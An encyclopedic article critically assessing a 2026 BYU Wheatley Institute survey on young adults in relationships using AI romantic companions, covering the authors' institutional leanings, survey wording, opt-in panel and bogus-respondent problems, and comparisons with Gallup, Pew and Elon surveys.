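# The 2026 BYU Wheatley study of AI romantic companions among young adults in relationships

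## The study and what it measured

For *Secret Soulmates* (2026), Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 2,431 American adults aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. They found that 15% regularly chatted with an AI chatbot that simulates a romantic partner. More than half of these regular users had not fully told their human partner about it. Regular use was also associated with less stable relationships and poorer communication, though the survey could not establish whether the AI use or these problems came first.

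The Wheatley Institute and the Institute for Family Studies published the report on 19 May 2026. The first is a research centre at Brigham Young University (BYU) in Provo, Utah, and the second is a nonprofit in Charlottesville, Virginia. In the subtitle on the cover, AI romantic companions "Are Starting to Impact" real-life relationships. The suggested citation and the Wheatley Institute's summary page use "Are Impacting" instead. Both wordings imply an effect that a survey of this kind cannot establish.

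### The authors and their institutes

The lead author, Brian Willoughby, is a professor in BYU's School of Family Life and an associate editor of the *Journal of Sex Research*. Jason Carroll directs the Wheatley Institute's Marriage and Family Initiative, and his staff page there lists "modern threats to marriage" among his subjects. Michael Toscano runs the Family First Technology Initiative at the Institute for Family Studies and has campaigned for laws to make technology safer for children. The other two authors, Rebekah Hakala and Katrina Morris, were students at BYU. Willoughby and Carroll are also senior fellows of the Institute for Family Studies, so that institute's name on the cover is not an outside check on the Wheatley Institute.

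The Wheatley Institute says its mission is to strengthen society through research that "fortifies the key institutions of family, religion, and constitutional government". BYU belongs to The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and the institute's *Family* page opens with a line from L. Tom Perry, a late apostle of that church, describing family as "the key to eternal happiness". The Institute for Family Studies says it exists to strengthen marriage and family life and to advance the welfare of children. Its staff call it "the indispensable truth-telling voice defending the family" on its *About Us* page, where they also list programmes to reverse the decline of marriage and raise birth rates.

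Both institutes promote marriage and family life, which is a reason to check the work but not to dismiss it. Their commitment is easiest to see in the wording. In one heading of the report's summary, the authors write that secret soulmates "decrease the stability of real-life relationships", but in the text beneath it they acknowledge that the direction of causation is unclear. They also call exchanges with AI companions "counterfeit" by nature, a moral and philosophical position that no survey answer could confirm or refute. On the other hand, they reported that regular users were somewhat more satisfied with their relationships, which fits their argument poorly, and they disclosed enough about their questions for an outsider to find the weak points.

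### What an AI romantic companion is

An AI romantic companion is a chatbot that someone uses to simulate a romantic, sexual or emotional relationship. Most of the exchange is text. The user writes a message, and a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, replies in the manner of a girlfriend, a husband or a fictional character. The model works by continuing the text it receives, so an app can keep a character consistent by sending the model a description of that character with each message. The app can imitate memory by also sending details saved from earlier chats, such as a birthday or a quarrel with a sister.

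Many services offer more than text. The 2026 review *Human 2.0* lists voice, images and augmented reality, in which the phone overlays a figure on the camera's view of the room. On many platforms, users also choose the companion's face, body, clothes and personality, as Willoughby and Carroll explained in *Counterfeit Connections*, an Institute for Family Studies essay on their earlier survey. Some platforms generate sexually explicit pictures of the companion.

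Users commonly role-play with chatbots, writing a scene together in which each plays a character. For *Are AI relationships misunderstood?*, a BU News Service reporter interviewed a woman named Storm, who chats with a companion called Zeke for at most an hour a day. She plays "Vivian", an idealised version of herself, and keeps her real life out of the conversation. She says the role-play showed her what she wanted in a human partner, and she has since married someone she describes as almost the same person as Zeke.

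People responded emotionally to chatbots long before language models existed. *'My Dataset of Love'* (2025) begins its short history with ELIZA, a 1960s program that followed simple rules but still evoked considerable emotion in its users. Replika, an app that offers a virtual friend or lover, launched in 2017. Character.AI, where people talk with invented characters, followed in 2021.

Replika and Character.AI are dedicated companion apps. Muldoon and Parke write in *Cruel companionship* (2025) that such apps often have human-like avatars, adjustable personalities, and an ability to adapt to the user's preferences. Autonomy Institute's *Me Myself and AI* (2025) also lists long-term memory. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is made for answering questions and doing tasks, but a user can instruct it to take a name and behave like a boyfriend.

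The two kinds of product tend to attract romantic users in different ways. Someone who downloads Replika usually knows what it is for. Attachment to a general chatbot may develop by accident, according to Zachary Boyd, a BYU mathematician who advises the state of Utah on AI policy. Atwood (2026) interviewed him for *Love Artificially*, in BYU's magazine. Willoughby told Atwood that a person usually starts with meal plans and emails, then asks for relationship advice, and ends up treating the chatbot as a confidant.

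This makes it hard to separate companion users from everyone else. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), a comparison of heavy ChatGPT users with heavy Replika users, describes a continuum from "assistant" to "companion" along which a single user can move. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Imagining the Digital Future, reports that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with general chatbots, a much wider category than romance.

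Respondents to the 2026 survey used ChatGPT more than any other platform. Some used Gemini or Grok, and many reported using specialised programs for romantic or sexual content, but the authors give no percentage for any of them. The missing breakdown matters especially for the sexual questions. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, still restricted erotic content in September 2026 and had set no launch date for its proposed "adult mode". Respondents who often generated explicit material were therefore probably doing much of it on other platforms.

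### The earlier survey and the gap it left

Willoughby had studied pornography and young adults' dating for years before he turned to AI. In 2024 he ran an exploratory national survey, and the Wheatley Institute published the results as "Counterfeit Connections" on 13 February 2025. The survey included 2,969 adults of all ages, single people among them, and oversampled young adults. The questions covered romantic chatbots, AI-generated pornography, and social media accounts that post AI images of idealised men and women. The press release, Wheatley Institute's *Virtual Valentines* (2025), highlighted the finding that 19% of adults had chatted with an AI system meant to simulate a romantic partner.

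Willoughby, Carson Dover, Hakala and Carroll published an academic paper, "Artificial connections", later the same year in the *Journal of Social and Personal Relationships*. It has the same number of respondents, so it is evidently based on the same survey. Dolan (2025) summarised it for the psychology news site PsyPost in *Romantic AI use is surprisingly common and linked to poorer mental health*.

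The two publications differ in tone on mental health, which matters when reading the 2026 report. In their essay for the Institute for Family Studies, Willoughby and Carroll called companion apps "strongly linked" to a higher risk of depression. According to the press release, over half of the men who used AI for sexual or romantic purposes were at risk for depression, compared with 29% of the men who did not. In the journal paper, the researchers adjusted for age, gender, religious attendance and social media use, and found a small but statistically significant association. Both statements can be accurate, since a large raw gap often shrinks once researchers compare similar people, but the essay alone gives a stronger impression than the journal analysis supports.

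The paper also reported that people in committed relationships were more likely than single people to say they used romantic chatbots, the result most directly relevant to the new study. This does not fit the common picture of users as lonely single men. But the survey was not designed to explore the result further. For instance, it included no question about which platforms people used.

*Secret Soulmates* says there is "almost no data" on how young adults in committed relationships use AI companions. The researchers wanted to learn how common the practice is, what these young adults do with the chatbots, whether their partners know, and how the use relates to the quality of the human relationship (the paper's word is "impact"). Their earlier data had already partly answered the first question, so the new contribution is mostly in the other three.

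The authors do not say when they collected the answers. Willoughby told Dolan in August 2025 that he and his colleagues had already completed a follow-up survey of young adults with much more detailed questions about companions, which was probably the survey used in this report. The source line under the charts in *Frustrated Young Couples Turn to AI Romantic Partners*, Statement's news article on the report, reads "2025 AI Companion Survey". It seems safest to treat the figures as describing 2025 rather than the month they were published.

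### What the survey asked

The study defines romantic AI companions as "artificial intelligence systems designed to simulate romantic, sexual, or emotional relationships with users". It does not state whether respondents saw this definition. The word "emotional" makes it broad enough that a chatbot that offers comfort and never flirts could qualify. The word "designed" narrows it, but ChatGPT was the most common platform even though OpenAI did not design it as a romantic companion. Respondents evidently answered based on how they used a chatbot, not what its makers intended. That is a sensible way to read the question, but it leaves each person to decide when a warm conversation with ChatGPT becomes romantic.

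The main question was somewhat narrower than the study's definition. It was whether people had "ever chatted with a romantic AI companion", meaning one that "acts like a committed romantic partner". Someone who only asks ChatGPT for advice about a boyfriend should answer "never". Someone who trades explicit messages with a series of characters, none of them anything like a committed partner, might also answer "never", although the definition would include them.

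Respondents answered on a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (often). The report labels only those two points, but the middle two are probably "rarely" and "sometimes", as in its chart for a different question. The study counts respondents who chose "often" as regular users.

The scale doesn't define "often" as a number of days or hours. Two people who both chat every Sunday evening could pick different answers if one has friends in mind who never do it and the other has friends in mind who do it nightly. Based on other surveys, the authors believe "often" means at least once a month, but the scale provides no way to check this.

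The question as printed also sets no time period. A married woman of 28 who talked to Replika every night at 23, when she was single, could truthfully answer "often" to a question that begins "Have you ever". The authors interpret the answers as current behaviour alongside a current relationship, which is probably right for most respondents, though the published wording does not guarantee it. In *Simulated Soulmates*, an Institute for Family Studies essay that accompanied the report, three of the authors wonder whether some people started with an AI companion before they met their partner and never gave it up.

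Other questions on the same scale covered romantic or sexual role-play, generating explicit content, and masturbating while chatting. The survey also asked why respondents used companions, how much their partner knew, whether secrecy was acceptable, whether AI companion use counts as cheating, and whether they wished their partner were more like the AI. Short sets of questions covered satisfaction, communication and stability in the human relationship. Stability is a score on three self-report questions, and the authors did not follow couples to see who later separated. The survey also asked about pornography use and frequency of sex.

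### What kind of survey it was

Qualtrics, an online survey company, recruited the respondents from its existing panels and filled quotas for sex, region and race. These are opt-in panels, whose members signed up to take online surveys for rewards. Organisers of probability-based panels instead recruit members by random sampling, so that nearly everyone in the population has a known chance of being included. Quotas can give an opt-in sample the same share of women or Southerners as the country has, but they cannot show whether people who join survey panels are more drawn to chatbots than other people are.

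*Secret Soulmates* is a cross-sectional survey. It questioned people only once, so it cannot show which of two linked things came first. Suppose a man reports both a shaky engagement and a nightly chat with an AI girlfriend. The engagement may have been failing before he started using the app, or he may have lost interest in the engagement afterwards, and his answers would look the same in either case.

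## Who answered the survey, and how far the answers can be trusted

Willoughby and colleagues do not say which opt-in panels Qualtrics used or how those panels recruited their members. Panel companies usually advertise on social media, on search engines and even in video games, according to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science*. The pay is low. YouGov, one of the more respected firms, gives members 500 to 1,000 points for a short survey and charges 25,000 points for a $15 gift card, so earning one takes at least 25 surveys. Many people join in good faith, but the panels pay them for finishing surveys whether or not they answer truthfully.

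### From the panel to the final sample

People who accepted the invitation first answered screening questions, which Qualtrics used to fill its quotas. A quota is a target share for a group. Once enough Southerners have entered, for example, Qualtrics turns any others away. The study's targets mirror the national population. They were 52% women; 38% from the South, 24% from the West, 21% from the Midwest and 17% from the Northeast; and 62% White, 18% Hispanic and 10% Black.

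Those who got through saw a consent document that outlined the study and the topics of the questions. Researchers have to provide this, but knowing the subject can influence who stays. Someone who finds romantic chatbots silly may close the page, and so may someone who uses one and would rather not discuss it. The study does not report how many people left at this point, so it is unclear whether their leaving skewed the results, or in which direction.

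The survey included attention checks, which are questions with a stated right answer, such as "If you are reading this, select strongly agree". Qualtrics supplied technical data to flag possible bots, which are programs that fill in surveys automatically. The authors then looked for straight-lining, where someone consistently picks the highest or lowest value, and removed responses they judged inaccurate.

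The printed example of an attention check does little to detect yea-saying, the habit of agreeing whatever the question, because a person who selects "strongly agree" for every item passes it without reading. The search for straight-liners, people who give the same answer throughout, should have caught the most blatant cases, and the other attention checks may have had different correct answers.

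The report omits the fieldwork dates and how many people the researchers removed. It also does not mention weighting, the usual practice of counting some answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population. It gives no margin of error, which for a random sample of this size would be about 1.4 percentage points either side of the 15%. Leaving it out is defensible, because a margin of error measures chance variation in random sampling, and this sample was not random. But the large sample is not evidence that the 15% is accurate, because adding respondents does not correct for an unrepresentative sample or false answers.

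### How the sample compares with its quotas

The final sample does not match the targets. The authors give no final figures for region, but they do for sex and race.

| Group | Quota | Final sample |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52% | 58.9% |
| White | 62% | 55.9% |
| Hispanic | 18% | 11.4% |
| Black | 10% | 9.3% |
| Asian and all other groups | 10% (the remainder) | 23.5% |

The surplus of women probably has an innocent explanation. The report refers to a "final sample of young adults within romantic relationships", which suggests that the researchers applied the quotas to a larger sample and then removed the single people. Women tend to marry younger than men, so a balanced group of 18- to 30-year-olds will usually contain more partnered women than partnered men.

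The surplus of women barely affects the headline figure. Among men, 17.7% said they often chat with an AI romantic companion, compared with 13.0% of women. If women had made up 52% of the sample instead of 58.9%, the overall rate would have been 15.3% rather than 14.9%.

The race figures are stranger. In the final sample, 19.0% are "other", a group that includes people of mixed race, American Indians, Alaska Natives, Pacific Islanders and anyone who chose "other". The White and Hispanic shares were each more than six percentage points below target. Dropping single people might explain some of this. Respondents may also have answered two differently worded questions, so that someone counted as Hispanic at screening later chose "other" from a longer list. The authors do not discuss these gaps.

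The survey had no quota for sexual orientation. In the final sample, 15.1% described themselves as completely or mostly homosexual and 16.9% as bisexual, so nearly a third were not mainly heterosexual. That looks high even for this age group, though the authors give no national figure for comparison. It could reflect who joins survey panels, or it could reflect careless answering, since people who click at random choose all the options about equally often, which inflates the smallest groups most. The sample alone cannot show which explanation is right. The authors adjusted for sexual orientation when they analysed relationship quality, but they report no such adjustment to the study's 15% estimate.

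The largest religious category, "another affiliation" (42.2%), combines Muslims, Jews, Latter-day Saints, agnostics and atheists. Readers therefore cannot tell how religious the sample was, or whether it included unusually many Latter-day Saints, whose church runs BYU.

### Bogus respondents in opt-in surveys

These imbalances matter less than whether the respondents told the truth. Some people make no effort to answer truthfully and want only to finish quickly and collect the reward. Survey researchers call them "bogus respondents", and they can make the results of a survey like this one much less accurate.

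Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) gives an example from February 2022, when Pew, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asked opt-in respondents whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. The true share of Americans with such a licence rounds to zero, but 12% of respondents under 30 and 24% of those who identified as Hispanic said yes.

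The same thing can happen with a question whose true answer nobody knows. In a December 2023 opt-in poll by YouGov and *The Economist*, 20% of American respondents under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, and the result made international news. A month later, Pew asked its own probability-based panel the question in the same words and got 3%. Douglas Rivers, YouGov's chief scientist, told Undark that the firm's staff had relaxed their standards for people under 30 to get enough of them. He said they should have excluded about half of that group.

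Rivers still defends opt-in polling. So few people now respond to random invitations, he argues, that "sprinkling a little bit of randomness" at the start does not produce a truly random sample, and YouGov has a good record on elections. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on bogus respondents (2026), Courtney Kennedy, then its vice president of methods, said opt-in polls can do about as well as probability-based ones at measuring what all adults think of, say, the president. But they tend to go wrong on young adults and on relatively rare behaviour, and *Secret Soulmates*
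 covers both.

Kennedy also explained that fraud concentrates in opt-in panels because it can pay far more there. Someone who opens five fake accounts, each taking 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could earn $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's own panel has one account, cannot volunteer for surveys, and could make about $22.

Pew published its most thorough test of the remedies in August 2026. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) applied three screening methods to the same 11,114 opt-in respondents and compared what remained. The respondents, surveyed in November 2024, came from the Lucid marketplace through a company called CloudResearch.

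The first method was a set of trap questions about things that virtually nobody has done. Respondents saw a list of social media platforms that included an invented one, Fizzypress, and 6% said they used it. 9% reported payments from the United States Railroad Administration, which closed in 1920. 8% said they had served on a Polar-class icebreaker, although only two were ever built, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. Overall, 1,963 people, or 18%, failed at least one trap question.

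The second was CloudResearch's automated prescreening system, which asks people a few short questions before a survey and examines their device and location. It was much stricter, and nearly half the sample failed at least one check. For the third, Mercer asked respondents for their name and address, looked for them in a national file of registered voters, and could match only 36% of the sample.

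To see whether screening improved the data, Mercer counted how many people answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 unrelated yes/no questions. Many of the questions asked about uncommon characteristics, so almost nobody should honestly reach 10. Before screening, 7% of all adults did, as did 10% of those aged 18 to 29. Removing the trapped respondents cut the share to 1% overall and no more than 2% in any demographic group. Prescreening cut it to 2% overall and 4% among young adults. Voter-file matching raised it to 12% overall and 25% among young adults, because many honest people had refused to give their address and many bogus respondents had supplied one that worked.

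The most important passage in Mercer's report for *Secret Soulmates* is about the ordinary checks for bogus respondents. Citing work by Pew and others, Mercer writes that looking for people who answer too fast, or who give the same answer to question after question, fails to catch most bogus respondents. Many attention checks fail too, and they confuse some honest people. A man of 50 who has told the panel he is 24 and engaged can follow an instruction to select "strongly agree" and then go back to making things up. Trap questions work better because the researcher already knows the true answer.

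Willoughby and colleagues mention no trap questions, and the two checks they describe most fully are standard ones. When the research group Epoch AI (2026) polled Americans about their use of AI, it included a fictitious AI service in its list of options, and the polling company Ipsos removed anyone who chose it. Willoughby and colleagues could easily have done the same with an invented companion app.

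Mercer's 18% comes from a different supplier, from a survey without quotas, and from before any screening, so it is not an estimate for the BYU sample. In *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023) compared five sources of respondents and found that people from Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely than people from Qualtrics to pass attention checks, follow instructions and give meaningful answers. That is a reason for caution about the supplier, though panels change and the comparison is over three years old.

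Probability-based panels have careless members too. In slides from March 2026, Gallup (2026) compared its own probability panel with opt-in panels on 21 possible warning signs of careless answering, before any data cleaning. Of Gallup's panel, 56.5% had none, compared with 38.2% of opt-in respondents. About 18% of opt-in respondents had four or more, compared with 3% of Gallup's panel.

### Answers written by AI

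Some respondents may have been bots. In November 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, published a paper describing an AI program that took surveys on its own and gave coherent answers. He called this a "potentially existential threat" to online survey research in the paper's abstract, which is reproduced in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). A later journal article, *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, warns that such programs can pass nearly all conventional quality checks.

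Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that these warnings run several things together. A person may ask a chatbot to help write an answer. A person may also hand an agent the link to one survey and let it fill in the form. It is much harder to run agents that keep up believable accounts on a panel for months without a human, and they argue that Westwood never showed this. (The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply. One of its authors works for Prolific, which sells survey samples, and another used to advise it.)

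Chatbot-written prose would do little harm to the BYU survey because its central questions offer fixed answers. Agents that complete the whole form could do more harm, but they were probably rare when the survey ran. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recorded keystrokes and pasted text in small surveys in July and August 2025. The share of participants who showed signs of chatbot help with written answers ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, but Xu and Malkin saw nobody using an agent that operates the browser. Willoughby had apparently finished collecting data by that August.

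Estimates from later surveys disagree. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a preprint from April 2026, covers 5,200 people recruited from 10 platforms. It reports detecting AI agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or fewer on every other platform, and even the detected agents looked more like older scripted bots. Prolific funded the work and built the detection tool. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Westwood, who declined to take part in the study, said outsiders could not verify the claims because Prolific had not released the tool to them. Natalia Pinzón, an independent expert on survey integrity, called the analysis rigorous. Robinson's *The Bots Have Arrived* puts autonomous agents at under 0.1% of traffic at CloudResearch, which also has a commercial interest in the answer.

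However, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that the share of participants who failed AI-detection tests ranged from 6% to 41% across seven platforms, compared with 2.4% among people tested in person. Careless humans can also fail these tests, which may explain part of the difference.

Dishonest humans are a more serious problem than AI agents for a survey from 2025. In the Prolific-funded preprint, the differences in human data quality between types of platform were several times larger than the effect of agents. Much apparent bot activity also comes from humans. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, recounts how the researcher Leib Litman's group traced it to people abroad with little English who were trying to earn money. Anyone repeating the BYU survey now would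 have to take agents more seriously. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing text detectors do little better than chance when an agent imitates one consistent person throughout, although the agent's behaviour still leaves traces.

### How far bogus answers could inflate the 15%

A short formula shows what is at stake. Let *p* be the true rate of regular use, *b* the share of bogus respondents in the sample, and *q* the share of those bogus respondents who answer "often". Then:

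observed rate = (1 − *b*)*p* + *bq*

In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 people, 150 say they often chat with an AI romantic companion. If 100 of the 1,000 respondents are bogus (*b* = 10%) and 80 of those chose "often" (*q* = 80%), only 70 of the 900 genuine respondents are regular users. The true rate is then 7.8%, about half the reported 15%.

The error equals *b*(*q* − *p*), so it depends on how much more likely bogus respondents are than genuine ones to choose "often". If they were less likely to choose it, the survey would understate the true rate. The table gives the true rate behind an observed 15% under different assumptions.

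| Share of bogus respondents who answer "often" | 5% of sample bogus | 10% bogus | 18% bogus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15.5% | 16.1% | 17.2% |
| 25% | 14.5% | 13.9% | 12.8% |
| 50% | 13.2% | 11.1% | 7.3% |
| 80% | 11.6% | 7.8% | 0.7% |

Bogus respondents don't usually answer at random. If they did, they would pick "often" on a four-point scale a quarter of the time, which would do only modest harm. The survey firm SSRS describes an extreme "positivity bias" in many of their answers, which would raise *q*. Mercer also found that inattentive people favour options near the top of a list, which would lower *q* on a scale that begins with "never".

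Two of the earlier examples give a rough idea of its size. Of the 18% of respondents who fell for Mercer's traps, between a third and just over half said yes to any given one. In the Holocaust poll, if half of the under-30s were bogus respondents and the true rate was 3%, then about 37% of the bogus half must have agreed with the statement. Neither question used a four-point scale, which would give people more ways to avoid the top answer. An assumption of 80% is therefore on the pessimistic side.

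The study's figures also limit how much people who answered "often" to every question about companions could have inflated the results. Only 8% of the sample said they often masturbate while chatting with a companion, so these people make up at most 8% of it. If that whole 8% were bogus, the true rate of regular chatting would be 7.6%. The true rate could be even lower, but only if other bogus respondents chose "often" for chatting and a less frequent answer for masturbation. This makes the bottom right corner of the table, where almost nobody really uses a companion regularly, hard to believe.

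Nobody has shown how many bogus respondents this sample contains. The study's checks will have removed some, and using several kinds of check is better than using one. In a 2020 study, Pew estimated that bogus respondents made up 4% to 7% of opt-in samples, compared with 1% of probability-based ones, so the 5% column is a reasonable starting point. At that level, bogus answers inflate the result somewhat, but the true rate stays above 11% even if four in five bogus respondents answer "often". The 10% column is also plausible, because the respondents are young and the checks were mostly of the kind that Mercer found inadequate.

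The pattern of answers is mildly reassuring too. Regular use falls from 15% for chatting to 13% for role-play, 11% for generating explicit content and 8% for masturbation, roughly as one would expect if most people were reading the questions. The higher rates among men are weaker evidence of honest answers. They fit common assumptions about men and sexual technology, but the share of men who failed Mercer's trap questions was also nine percentage points higher than the share of women.

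## How common romantic AI use is among young adults

Bogus answers are one reason to doubt the 15%. Another is that surveys by other organisations mostly give lower figures. Willoughby and colleagues call their result "slightly higher" than the 10% Gallup found among young adults, but it is 50% higher. They also acknowledge that an exact rate is hard to determine when behaviour changes this quickly.

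### Use by sex and marital status

The study's charts show what share of each group chose "often" for four activities.

| Activity | Everyone | Men | Women | Dating | Engaged | Married |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI romantic companion | 15% | 17.7% | 13.0% | 13.3% | 10.5% | 17.3% |
| Romantic or sexual role-play | 13% | 15.2% | 11.7% | 12.2% | 13.7% | 14.5% |
| Generating sexual content | 11% | 13.8% | 9.8% | 10.6% | 11.4% | 12.7% |
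| Masturbating while chatting | 8% | 12.3% | 5.9% | 8.0% | 7.8% | 10.9% |

The 2026 BYU Wheatley study describes men as "about 5% more likely" than women to use companions. This figure is in percentage points, and the gaps range from 3.5 points for role-play to 6.4 for masturbating while chatting. In relative terms, men were about a third more likely than women to chat often and about twice as likely to masturbate while chatting.

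The researchers describe all the differences between men and women as statistically significant at p < .001, meaning that if men and women behaved alike, chance would produce gaps this large less than once in a thousand samples. They cannot have been testing the percentages in the table, because the role-play gap, with about 1,000 men and 1,430 women, gives roughly p = .01. They presumably compared average scores on the whole four-point scale, which uses more of the data. Both calculations assume a random sample, which this was not.

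More surprisingly, married young adults "seemed particularly prone" to use companions, according to the report. They scored significantly higher than dating people on all four activities. The differences between married and engaged people were mostly not significant, even though engaged people had the lowest rate of chatting. Engaged people were also more likely to say they often role-play with a companion than to say they often chat with one, which is odd, since role-play is a kind of chatting. The engaged group may be small, but the report does not give group sizes, so it is hard to tell how much of this is noise.

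Marriage may have little to do with the higher rate. Married people under 30 tend to be older than people who are dating, and the authors report no adjustment for age in this comparison. False ages could also contribute, because a 45-year-old who claims to be 28 to get into a paid survey is more likely to be married than a real 22-year-old. If the answers are honest, the table is evidence against the idea that people give up AI companions when they marry, but it doesn't show that marriage makes anyone more likely to start using them.

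### What "often" and "experimented" cover

The authors infer that "often" means at least once a month "based on other surveys", which they do not name at that point. They may have meant Gallup's, the only survey for which they quote a monthly figure. If so, the reasoning is circular, because they would be using Gallup's time period to interpret their own scale and then comparing the two results as though both measured monthly use.

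The inference could also make the 15% figure too low. Someone who talks to an AI girlfriend every other week might well choose the point below "often", but would have been counted if the researchers had asked directly about monthly use.

The report's figures for less frequent users of AI companions are inconsistent. In the summary, "another 20% to 30%" had at least experimented with an AI romantic companion, but in the body, the figure for chatting is 34%. The summary may be covering several activities, since 27% had experimented with generating explicit content, but 34% is still outside the range and the report gives no explanation.

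"Experimented" is also a loose description. The authors appear to have applied it to everyone who chose one of the two middle points on the scale, which would include a woman who has chatted with the same AI boyfriend now and then for two years.

Adding the 34% to the 15% gives 49%, so about half of the sample said they had ever chatted with an AI that acts like a committed romantic partner. This is much harder to believe than the 15%. *Gen Z believes using AI is making their colleagues dumb and lazy* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a 2026 Pew figure that 66% of Americans aged 18 to 29 have ever used an AI chatbot for any purpose. If 49% were right for that whole age group, three in four chatbot users would have tried one as a romantic partner. People in relationships may differ from other young adults, and some users may not think of Replika as a chatbot, but neither seems likely to explain such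 a high number. Willoughby's earlier survey, with data from 2024, put the share at about one in four adults in their twenties.

### Surveys by Gallup, Pew and Elon University

Three other surveys are close enough in date and subject to compare. Gallup conducted the first for the Walton Family Foundation and the *Harvard Business Review*, and EMARKETER's *Gen Z Adults Tend to Use AI for Productivity* (2026) describes its basic method. Pew conducted the second, which Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) reported in *Americans and AI 2026*. Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, ran the third with the university's polling unit, and *Washington Post* staff helped write the questionnaire.

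| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | What the question covered | Result for young adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willoughby and colleagues | Probably 2025 | 2,431 partnered adults aged 18–30, opt-in panels | Ever chatting with an AI that "acts like a committed romantic partner" | 15% "often" |
| Gallup, as described by EMARKETER | October 2025 | 2,473 adults aged 18–28, "nationally representative" | Using a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month | 10% |
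| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew) | 17–23 February 2026 | 5,119 adults of all ages, probability-based panel | Ever using chatbots for companionship | 7% of those aged 18–29 |
| Imagining the Digital Future (Elon) | 18–22 May 2026 | 4,031 adult internet users, YouGov's opt-in panel | Using AI for romantic chat in the past six months | About 4% of those aged 18–29 (worked out below) |

Gallup's question is the closest to the BYU one, but details about it are limited. The wording about a girlfriend or boyfriend comes from Willoughby and colleagues' account of the survey. They write in their introduction that the 10% had used a chatbot this way "in the last month", but in their summary they write "at least once a month". A student who tried an AI boyfriend once and never went back could fit the first description but not the second.

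EMARKETER's *Study shows Gen Z relies on AI for work* reports that 74% of the sample had used a chatbot in the past month and that 10% see AI as a romantic partner, without specifying whether the 10% is a share of all respondents or only of those recent users. If it covers only recent users, the rate among all young adults is 0.74 × 0.10, or 7.4%. The phrase "nationally representative" does not establish that Gallup recruited the sample at random, because pollsters also use it for opt-in samples weighted to match the population.

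Pew's sample is the most trustworthy of the four, but its question is the least specific. According to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), 7% of adults aged 18 to 29 ever use chatbots for companionship and 20% use them for emotional support or advice. These percentages are of all adults in that age group, including those who never use a chatbot. Romance seems to be one kind of companionship, so 7% is a rough upper limit on romantic use. The true share could be higher because some people may not count their use as companionship. For example, a man who uses Grok for explicit role-play may think of it as entertainment, and 33% of the age group said they use chatbots for fun.

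The Elon figure needs some arithmetic, because the researchers asked about romance only after a screening question. They first identified people who had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, and called them "AI companion users". These made up 27% of adult internet users. Of this group, 9% had used AI for romantic chat. The share of all adult internet users is therefore:

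0.27 × 0.09 = 0.024, or 2.4%

The share is somewhat higher for young adults. Among 18- to 29-year-olds, 36% counted as companion users, and 10% of companion users aged 18 to 44 had used AI for romantic chat. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of 3.6% of 18- to 29-year-olds. This assumes that companion users under 30 are as likely to have romantic chats as companion users aged 18 to 44 overall. If they were twice as likely, the estimate would be about 7%.

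The 27% itself is not comparable with the BYU study's 15%. Imagining the Digital Future counted people as companion users if they had used AI "to amuse or entertain themselves", which would include someone who asked Gemini for limericks. About two-thirds of the group had used AI this way.

The gap between men and women is also much wider, in relative terms, in the Elon data than in the BYU study. Multiplying the same two percentages for men (30% and 11%) and for women (24% and 6%) gives 3.3% of men and 1.4% of women among adult internet users, so men were more than twice as likely to have had romantic chats. The BYU gap could be narrower because careless answers added about the same number of percentage points to both sexes, or because young couples really do differ from adults in general.

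### Older surveys and looser questions

In November 2024, the Institute for Family Studies (2024) published a YouGov survey of 2,000 adults under 40, of whom 1% said they already had an AI friend. Among those neither married nor living with a partner, 7% were open to a romantic partnership with an AI. The gap between this 1% and the 15% that the same institute co-published 18 months later is not good evidence of rapid growth, because having "an AI friend" suggests a lasting bond, while a person can chat with a romantic companion without feeling attached to it. This difference matters a lot, since in the earlier Wheatley survey, also from 2024, 19% said they had ever chatted with a simulated partner.

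AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption*, from July 2025, is less useful for measuring romantic use but has a better sample, drawn from a probability-based panel. It reports that relatively few people used AI for companionship, though adults under 30 did so more than adults overall.

Questions about a single flirtatious exchange produce higher figures. Talker Research, a commercial polling company, surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that 11% had had a flirty or romantic conversation with a chatbot, including 27% of Generation Z. The Generation Z figure is close to the one in four from the earlier Wheatley survey. Both figures count anyone who has ever used AI this way, not just regular users.

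Figures for AI "companion" use can be even higher. In November, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) described a different Gallup study, which covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third (33%) had used AI as a companion, but the study was about friendship and loneliness, so this figure doesn't support arguments about AI girlfriends.

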